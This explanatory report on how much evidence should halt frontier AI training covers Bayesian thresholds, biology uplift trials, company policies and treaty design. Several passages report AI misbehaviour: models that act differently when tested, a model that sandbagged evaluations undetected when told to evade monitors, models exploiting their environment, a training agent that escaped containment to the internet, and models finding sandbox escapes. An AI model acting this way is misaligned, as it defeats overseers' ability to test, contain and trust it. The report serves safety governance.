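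If evaluators would fail to elicit the capability from one dangerous model in ten, their test's sensitivity can't exceed 90%, however carefully they score the answers. If the test also flags 10% of harmless models and the threshold for halting is a 1% probability of danger, a clean result can't clear any model whose probability of being dangerous was above about 8% before the test.

Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

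### Why a high score can mislead

Tests can also make a harmless model look dangerous, because most are easier than the real task. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out, evaluators can't watch an amateur try to build a biological weapon with AI, so they can only check something related, such as whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test about making a pathogen. Even tests based on real data may be too tidy. When OpenAI introduced a new set of laboratory tasks in November 2026, it warned that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab work.

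*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that standard tests may overestimate a model because their tasks resemble the ones it trained on, or underestimate it because eliciting its best performance is expensive. The paper recommends also giving models a few long, realistic tasks and letting a person help when an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, gets in the way. These changes make average scores harder to compare, but a halt trigger should depend on the best a model can do, since a criminal could give it the same help.

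A poor score on an easy test is strong evidence of safety if the evaluators have elicited the model's abilities properly, because nearly every model that could guide someone through making a weapon could also answer basic questions about the process. A good score is weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models can answer those questions too. As models improve and nearly all of them score well, the test stops distinguishing between them.

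### From limit evals to a laboratory trial

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed preparing for that problem with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous capability that anyone could realistically run within about a year. A limit eval for biological weapons might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making one. For hacking, experts from a mid-level government program might use the model to attempt very difficult attacks on consenting organizations.

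A limit eval, the hardest test, would also help developers design cheaper ones, because a model that can't do something the limit eval requires will probably fail the limit eval too. A model that does well on a limit eval might still be unable to cause harm outside the laboratory, but developers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argued that they should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. This amounts to halting on evidence short of proof, though the paper doesn't say how probable the danger must be.

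Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, later asked for more demanding tests that could confirm a serious risk as well as rule one out. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran what is probably the closest trial yet to Karnofsky's biology test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with some safeguards switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

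Four people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The AI group's success rate at growing cells was 69%, against 55% for the internet group, but the difference could have been due to chance. After combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

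*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study of models from the same period, found a much larger effect. Novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The novices with AI also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. An evaluator who saw only this study would think the models much more dangerous than one who saw only the laboratory trial.

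Both results can be correct, because answering questions about a virus is different from making one. But neither group of novices got the most out of the models. In the computer-based study, the models alone often scored higher than the people using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and people in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A more skilled user might have done better, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

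### How much did the laboratory trial prove?

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. We can use these figures as the trial's sensitivity in the formula. We'll assume that if the AI were useless, the trial would have found no significant effect 95% of the time.

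If a dangerous model triples the odds, the likelihood ratio of a null result is 27/95, or 0.28, which would lower a 5% prior to about 1.5%. If it only doubles the odds, the ratio is 64/95, or 0.67, and the same prior falls only to 3.4%. The actual result was somewhat more reassuring than a bare null, because the AI group did slightly worse. Still, eight weeks of work by 153 people might not have been enough to clear a model under a 1% threshold.

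A later analysis makes the result less reassuring about newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that they mainly lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

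Bad advice from the models may explain part of the difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. An evaluator who used the trial to clear a 2026 model would be relying on a result from a weaker model.

The trial is also a rare case where people recorded their estimates before and after a test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed biologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. After learning this, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

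These percentages aren't directly comparable to a 1% halt threshold, because they are estimates of the chance of an outbreak from any human cause, not the chance that a particular model is dangerous. But they suggest that even a large, careful trial changes informed opinion only modestly, so the prior would still matter a great deal after the test.

### Strength of evidence or final probability?

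A treaty could require evidence of a certain strength, or it could require a certain probability of danger once the evaluator has considered everything. Kaplow's *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (2013) explains that the likelihood ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, while the final probability also depends on the prior.

Suppose a treaty halted training whenever the evidence was at least eight times as probable from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. With evidence that just met this standard, the probability of danger would be 0.8% for a prior of 0.1%, 30% for a prior of 5%, and 77% for a prior of 30%. The rule would halt some models that were almost certainly harmless and let others continue despite a serious risk.

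Kaplow shows that when a decision controls future conduct, the strength of evidence required should vary with both the prior and the costs of error. In the terms used for halts, the evaluator should halt when

likelihood ratio > (probability harmless / probability dangerous) × (C(needless) / C(miss)),

where the two probabilities are the priors. For a 5% prior and a miss that is 99 times as bad as a needless halt, the right-hand side is 19/99, or 0.19. Even evidence that points moderately toward safety is then too weak to prevent a halt. Under the balance of probabilities, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 19.

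Kaplow's formula for rules that work only by deterring people depends on how much harmful conduct the rule prevents and how much useful conduct it discourages. The prior probability plays no direct part. A separate procedure for penalizing developers that hide test results could therefore reasonably use a fixed standard for the strength of evidence, even though the decision to halt training should depend on the final probability.

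A treaty would be difficult because governments would have to agree on the prior. Lawyers have long objected to discussing priors in court, which Kaplow finds strange because nobody can work out whether guilt is more likely than not without one. A juror can keep the prior private, but if two rival governments did that, each could choose a low prior for its own developers and a high one for the other's, and both could claim to be applying the 1% threshold.

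The easiest rule to write into a treaty is therefore one about strength of evidence. The treaty could name the tests, specify the tools and computing power the model must have, and state the score at which training stops. Inspectors from both countries could check whether a model had reached that score. The negotiators would still need the final probability to choose the score. A technical annex could give a prior for each class of model and the estimated error rates of each test, then set the score so that models allowed to continue had less than a 1% probability of danger. The annex would have to require a halt for any class of models that no available test could clear, unless the developer produced other evidence.

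The annex would need regular revision. With the 80% test from the first example, a clean result leaves a 0.9% probability of danger if the prior is 4%. If models improve until the prior is 20%, the same clean result leaves 5.3%. A treaty that kept the old score would then allow training to continue when the probability of danger was more than five times its intended threshold.

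## What standard have AI developers applied when they were unsure?

OpenAI and Anthropic have several times taken precautions against a model before they had shown that it was dangerous. Neither company said how probable the danger had to be, so we have to infer their standards from the evidence they had at the time and what they gave up in response.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in four weeks

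OpenAI has a set of internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, that ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a general goal.

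On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The announcement gave no scores or probability. OpenAI called its assessment preliminary and had not classified Astra as Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out.

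OpenAI then paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. Work that met them continued under closer monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The weak evidence led to a partial halt, and each paused project could resume by improving its security.

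On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and the model's behavior. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says OpenAI slowed down because of both the preliminary evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, which involved other models. The company later described the two-week pause mainly as a response to the break-in. We therefore don't know whether OpenAI would have stopped this training solely because it could not rule out a dangerous capability.

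By 1 September, OpenAI had much better evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

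Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. This is strong evidence, but OpenAI's definition refers to "many" critical systems and these examples cover only a few, so even the final finding involved some extrapolation.

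The finding did not stop training. OpenAI had restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, and it released the model on 3 September. By then the company was asking whether its safeguards were good enough, and it believed they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

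The published evidence for that belief is mixed. In tests with requests designed to get around safety training, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. Other layers of protection might have caught the requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks with a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding system. Sol took it in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. None of these figures measures the probability of severe harm, and "sufficiently" leaves open how low that probability has to be.

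### What one correct alarm can tell us

OpenAI acted 25 days before it had enough evidence for a firm conclusion. If it had waited, it would have spent those weeks developing a model with Critical capabilities under weaker security. We can't tell whether acting early prevented any harm, but the case shows that a developer can act on a few days of preliminary tests while it gathers better evidence.

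One correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms are right. Even if only 5% were right, the first would be correct one time in twenty. To measure the false-alarm rate, we would need to know how many harmless models set off the alarm. Sol didn't, since OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical, so the process doesn't flag every model. But one or two models are far too few to estimate a rate, and OpenAI both raised the alarm and later confirmed it.

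Without a probability threshold, "cannot rule out" is as vague as "reasonable doubt". No test can show that the probability of danger is exactly zero, so an evaluator who took the phrase literally would have to halt every run. OpenAI presumably had a threshold above zero in mind when it decided that it could rule out Critical capabilities for Sol but not for Astra.

OpenAI uses a similar rule for individual alerts. Automated monitors watch its models during training and page the safety, security and research teams if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. This is sensible for a single task, since a needless pause may waste only a few hours of computing. Applying the rule to a whole training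 run would be much more expensive.

### The September pause had a different cause

OpenAI's next pause followed an actual incident. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to answer research questions using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the system that blocked internet addresses and contacted a public chatbot for help. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

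IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe, was based on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Nobody had to estimate how likely this assumption was to be wrong, because the agent had just reached the internet. Halting a run after such an event avoids most of the difficulty of proving that a model has a given capability. But it works only after a safeguard has failed, and for some dangers the first failure could be catastrophic.

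OpenAI instead had to decide how much proof it needed before resuming. It said it would wait until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. That testing may have been more useful than the repair, because finding one hole suggests there are others. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published three weeks after the pause, reports that when the company set its own models to attack the new defenses, they found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

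The incident also shows that a low standard of proof is of little use if the halt doesn't work. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A delay like this reduces the share of the harm that a halt prevents. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh run rather than continue training the escaped model, so it lost the training already done on that model.

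### Earlier precautions cost much less than a halt

Anthropic had used the "cannot rule out" standard more than a year before Astra. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this. In one trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on planning how to acquire a biological weapon as people with only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the danger for every earlier model, but decided that it could not do so for this one.

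Anthropic kept the model on sale, but added filters to block dangerous biological and chemical questions and made the model's weights harder to steal. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, an early version increased the computing power needed to run the model by about 24% and led it to refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests.

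OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology anyway and released it with additional filters and monitoring. That December, OpenAI went further and began planning as though each new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). This means acting on the prior probability alone, before there is a test result for the model.

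| Decision | What the company knew | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It could not exclude serious help with weapons | Computing power for filters, some harmless answers |
| High rating for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It had no definitive evidence of the High level | Similar filters and monitoring |
| Astra slowdown, August 2026 | It could not exclude the Critical level | Delays to part of the model's development |
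| Wider pause, September 2026 | An agent had reached the internet | Work on its most capable models until 1 October, and one training run |

Safeguards like these need less proof than a halt because they cost less. Take the earlier invented example of a $2 billion halt that averts half of a $1 trillion harm, which gave a threshold of 0.4%. Suppose that filters and better security cost $50 million and avert 40% of the harm. They are worth adding as soon as the probability of danger exceeds

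$0.05 billion / $400 billion = about 0.013%.

The availability of such safeguards also weakens the case for a halt. Halting instead of adding them costs another $1.95 billion and, if the danger is real, prevents another $100 billion of harm, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of danger exceeds 1.95%. If the probability is between 0.013% and 1.95%, the evaluator should add the safeguards and let training continue. The decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent therefore don't show that either company would stop a run on the same evidence.

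The result depends on how well the safeguards work, and companies disagree about that. Just before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that it did not need one for its most capable models as long as its protections held. It supported this with a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither company was stopping. An evaluator who shared Anthropic's confidence would estimate that a halt averts almost no extra harm, so the threshold for halting would be very high.

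Safeguards have drawbacks, though. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. It also warned customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). These drawbacks last as long as the safeguards are in place, while the disruption from a pause ends soon after training resumes.

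### What the companies' own rules require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains something close to a halt trigger. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate for that level. Development can then continue, which is roughly what happened with Astra. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed, but the framework does not specify what probability they should require.

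OpenAI's trigger for self-improvement has a further problem. A model becomes Critical in this category if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognize this if it had a research agent with superhuman ability, or if its own progress sped up enough, for several months, to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The criticism is that this second condition would be met far too late. Three months of AI research at five times the 2024 speed would produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 speed. OpenAI would have proof of the acceleration only after that progress had happened, when the resulting models already existed. The first condition could give an earlier warning, but only if OpenAI had a reliable test for superhuman research ability and acted on an uncertain result. Even a condition that requires little proof can be met too late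 if it describes something that happens only at the end.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, puts more of the burden of proof on the team that wants to train. It recommends requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability can bring behavior that nobody has seen before.

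Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes who can stop a run under OpenAI's guidelines. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents the results in a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

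Giving each reviewer a veto has much the same effect as lowering the standard of proof for a halt. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe run and a 40% chance of approving a dangerous one. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them blocks a safe run is

1 − 0.9³ = about 27%,

and the chance that all three approve a dangerous one is 0.4³, or about 6%. The veto produces many more needless halts and far fewer missed dangers than leaving the decision to one of them. Real reviewers at one company read the same documents and face the same commercial pressure, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. The benefit would then be smaller. The guidelines also leave each reviewer to decide how much risk is too much.

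Austin Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026) why safety cases don't settle that question. By Long's account, engineers usually consider a system acceptably safe if using it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, but somebody still has to say what is unacceptable. Engineers also normally limit the argument to specified operating conditions and intended use. Those limits suit a machine that stays where people put it, but in the September incident the agent broke one of the conditions. A halt trigger for dangerous capabilities also largely concerns unintended use, such as by criminals or thieves.

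Alek Westover (2026) criticizes the whole approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. In the version Westover considers, a company must convince outside auditors that releasing a model is safe, and it halts development if they are not convinced. Westover argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. In Westover's view, auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they would approve dangerous models.

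If Westover is right that nobody can make such a case, a strict auditor should refuse every sufficiently capable model. Westover's prediction that auditors would approve them anyway is a judgment about incentives, and it is plausible when the standard is vague. An auditor who had to state a probability of danger and compare it with a published threshold would find it harder to hide a lenient decision. Westover also worries that auditors might make a company pause for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

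Part of the criticism would apply even if auditors could recognize every dangerous release. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected. A company close to building such a model may already hold research that a thief could use to build one. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this by requiring a safety case for training, before there is anything to release.

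Anthropic once had the clearest written rule on the burden of proof. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Claude Opus 4, the company had to show that a new model was far enough from a dangerous capability. If it could not, it had to treat the model as having that capability. This made "cannot rule out" an official standard, though the policy did not define how strong the evidence had to be.

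Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training whenever its safeguards were not ready. It now promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The first condition reflects the worry that rivals would overtake a company that stopped alone. The second sets a threshold for risk, but "significant" could mean 1% or 20%. Anthropic explains its assessments in regular Risk Reports, where it also plans to describe how it checks a sample of its training data and rewards against its published principles for its models' behavior. Outsiders can criticize the reasoning in these reports, but they have no fixed standard to hold the company to.

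### What governments have asked for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives more detail than most company policies. Signatories agree to define measurable levels of risk and to say in advance which levels they will accept. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that their evaluators did not uncover everything a model can do. They may proceed with development or release only if they find the risk acceptable. The burden of proof is therefore on the developer, and weaker tests require a larger margin. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", and each developer chooses its own acceptable level of risk.

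The companies' procedures for complying with such laws don't always cover models in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the EU rules and a California law on frontier AI, applies to the company's released models. It applies to internal models only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight. Another rule would have to cover a dangerous biological capability that appeared during training.

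Six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) counts four layers of oversight and reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits and board oversight determine who examines the evidence, but not how probable a danger must be before a company stops.

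Two more recent proposals have the same gap. In November 2026, Amodei outlined possible legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves, and control of the overall pace of development. OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the limit or what a developer must do to pass.

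### Pausing together, or capping the size of every run

An earlier proposal, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), tried to tie a halt directly to test results. Whenever a model failed a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, the developer would pause some of its research and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. All of them would then study the capability and resume once they had adequate precautions. Companies could do this voluntarily, sign contracts, hire a common auditor or be compelled by law.

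When companies pause together, one company's test result stops several companies' work, which raises the threshold for halting. But a joint pause also keeps rivals from gaining ground, and that change alone lowered the threshold from 10.4% to 0.4% in the earlier invented example. Whether the threshold rises or falls overall depends on which effect is larger. The scheme didn't specify how difficult the evaluations should be or how often a harmless model could be expected to fail them, so it set no standard of proof until someone chose the tests.

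*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, without requiring proof that the system had a dangerous capability. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by outside estimates, which is twenty times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much computing power would produce a dangerous system, and the consequences of guessing too high might be irreversible.

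Under this treaty, an evaluator would need to know only how much computing power a run used, which is far easier to measure than what the model can do. But the treaty would stop every large run, including those that would have produced harmless models. In the formula, it replaces the probability that a particular model is dangerous with the average for all models above the limit. If one run in a hundred above the limit would produce a catastrophic model, the ban requires the same 99-to-1 ratio as a 1% halt threshold. A ban with no end date also causes far greater losses per run than a halt of a few weeks.

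A fixed limit protects less as researchers learn to get more from the same amount of computing, so the draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Westover prefers rules of this general kind as a temporary measure, such as forbidding companies to use any model less than six months old for AI research, which an inspector could enforce by checking a date.

The only thing left to prove under such rules is whether somebody broke them. If satellite images and electricity records suggested a secret data center, inspectors would have to decide how strong the evidence must be to demand entry. A government accused of hiding one would probably insist on a much higher standard than its accusers.

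## How would developers and states respond to a low threshold?

The threshold formula assumes that the rule doesn't affect which models come up for testing. But developers would know the rule before they started training. Some would cancel or redesign runs, and some might stop looking for results that could halt training.

### Deterring dangerous runs and discouraging harmless ones

Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, modeled how people change their behavior when the standard of proof changes, building on a short article from 2011. Some people in the model have a chance to do something harmful. Others have a chance to do something harmless that investigators might mistake for it. Everyone knows which kind of act they are considering, and they go ahead if they would gain more than the expected penalty, which is

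chance of an investigation × chance that the court finds against them × size of the penalty.

A lower standard of proof raises the middle term for everybody. It deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. Lowering the standard is worthwhile if

harmful acts deterred × (harm − private gain) > harmless acts chilled × private gain.

In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow gives an example in which a slightly lower standard of proof raises the expected penalty from 100 to 110 for harmful acts and from 10 to 12 for harmless ones. People then give up harmful acts worth between 100 and 110 to them. If each act would have done 300 of harm, society gains about 300 − 105 = 195 per act. People also give up harmless acts worth about 11 each, so the change is worthwhile if it deters fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful one. If the expected penalty for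 harmless acts had instead risen from 60 to 62, each harmless act deterred would have been worth about 61, and the limit would be about three.

The best standard of proof therefore depends on how many people are close to changing their minds about whether to obey. If nearly every factory already obeys a rule against dumping waste, or nearly every factory ignores it, a small change in the standard has little effect.

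The model also shows why counting a rule's mistakes can be a misleading way to judge it. Suppose evaluators halt 20% of harmless training runs, and this risk deters 50 of the 100 developers who were planning one. The other 50 go ahead, and ten suffer a needless halt. If a stricter standard of proof cuts the risk to 15% and all 100 developers go ahead, there are 15 needless halts, even though each developer faces a lower risk of one. Similarly, if a rule worked perfectly and deterred every dangerous run, all of its halts would be needless, because only harmless runs would be left to halt.

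### A halt is more like refusing a license

Kaplow separately analyzes decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver, approve a drug or block a merger. A refusal prevents the harm directly, so officials don't need to deter anyone. The calculation is then close to the formula for p*. A driving examiner, for instance, should want more assurance of safety from someone who will carry hazardous substances than from someone who will drive an ordinary car.

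A halt works mostly by stopping a particular model from becoming more dangerous. Unlike a fine imposed afterward, it does this even if the developer did not know the model was dangerous and no other developer ever hears of the halt.

The two kinds of rule also prevent different acts. People who decide for themselves whether an act is worth the risk give up the acts they value least, whereas an evaluator who halts runs because of test results will stop valuable and trivial runs alike. The formula should therefore base the loss from a needless halt on the average harmless run that evaluators would stop, which may be worth far more than the runs developers would abandon voluntarily.

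Many rules both prevent harm and deter it. Suspending a drunk driver's license keeps that driver off the road and discourages others from driving drunk. For such rules, Kaplow weighs the combined benefits of prevention and deterrence against the combined harms. The possibility that regulators will block a merger also discourages companies from looking for partners. A developer deciding whether to build a large data center would similarly consider how often evaluators might halt the training runs planned for it.

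### Which runs would developers abandon or redesign?

To illustrate this for AI with invented figures, suppose a halt costs a developer $500 million and the chance of a halt depends on the threshold as follows:

| Type of run | Chance of a halt, high threshold | Expected cost | Chance of a halt, low threshold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 2% | $10 million | 10% | $50 million |
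| Dangerous | 40% | $200 million | 80% | $400 million |

If developers know whether a planned run is harmless or dangerous, moving to the low threshold makes them abandon harmless runs with an expected profit of $10 million to $50 million and dangerous runs with an expected profit of $200 million to $400 million. A run with an expected profit of $5 billion goes ahead under either threshold. The most profitable runs will often produce the most capable models, so the threat of a halt may deter developers least from the most dangerous runs. The agreement has to rely on halting those runs after they start.

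The low threshold does more good if it leads developers to redesign dangerous runs. Suppose a developer could make its model harmless by removing material about pathogens from the training data and restricting what the model practices, at a cost of $250 million. Under the low threshold, these changes reduce the chance of a halt from 80% to 10% and save an expected $350 million, so the developer makes them. Under the high threshold, they would save only $190 million, so the developer wouldn't make them.

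However, Kaplow's model assumes that people know whether their own act is harmful. A developer often can't know this until it has trained and tested the model. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that a planned run is dangerous, the chance of a halt under the low threshold is

(0.05 × 80%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 13.5%,

which amounts to an expected cost of $67.5 million. A developer that can't tell the two types apart faces this cost on every run, so the low threshold works like a tax on training. It would discourage small laboratories from starting harmless runs without steering large ones away from dangerous runs. Exempting classes of small models that are very unlikely to be dangerous would remove much of that burden.

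### When it pays not to test

With the same figures, a developer has a reason not to test if the agreement halts training only after a test flags the model. An untested run is then never halted, while testing exposes the developer to an expected loss of $67.5 million and brings it no advantage under the agreement. If a missing test is itself grounds for a halt, skipping the test costs the developer the full $500 million, and testing reduces the expected loss to $67.5 million.

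If a model's probability of danger before testing is already above a low threshold for overall danger, its developer can't avoid a halt by skipping tests. The worst arrangement would be a strict pass mark on tests that developers could avoid taking. The agreement would also need a timetable, perhaps requiring tests each time a run had used a certain amount of computing power, so that developers couldn't put off testing until training was finished.

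Developers could also test in private and disclose only the results they liked. The earlier test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If repeated attempts give independent results, a dangerous model has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of at least one clean result in three attempts. With a 5% prior, the probability of danger is 1.2% after a clean result from a single attempt, 2.5% after one selected from three attempts, and about 4.5% after one selected from ten.

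An evaluator who doesn't know about all of a developer's tests will be far too confident that the model is safe. Requiring developers to register each test before running it would help, as would giving inspectors the complete logs. The agreement should still encourage extra tests, provided the developer reports all of them.

### Making concealment cost more than a halt

A developer with a bad result will compare the cost of a halt with the risk of hiding the result. Let L be the cost of the halt, d the chance that inspectors discover the concealment, and F the fine for it. If they discover it, the developer suffers the halt and pays the fine, so hiding the result has an expected cost of d × (L + F). Reporting it costs L. Honesty is cheaper if

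F > L × (1 − d) / d.

If a halt would cost the developer $500 million and inspectors have a 25% chance of discovering a concealed positive result, the fine for concealment has to exceed $1.5 billion to deter it. If the chance is 10%, the fine has to exceed $4.5 billion. This assumes that the developer considers only money and that inspectors would discover the concealment in time to halt the run. A developer that promptly reports a positive result should not be fined, because any penalty for reporting makes concealment more attractive.

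Large fines are dangerous if investigators accuse the wrong company. But in Kaplow's formal model, raising the penalty and the standard of proof together can preserve deterrence while reducing the chilling of legitimate activity. Suppose courts punish 60% of guilty companies and 20% of innocent ones, with a fine of 100. The expected fine is 60 for a guilty company and 20 for an innocent one. If a stricter standard lowers those rates to 30% and 5% and the fine doubles to 200, the expected fine stays at 60 for a guilty company but falls to 10 for an innocent one.

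This is a good reason to require strong proof before punishing concealment, but not before halting a run, because a larger fine later would not undo the harm from letting it continue.

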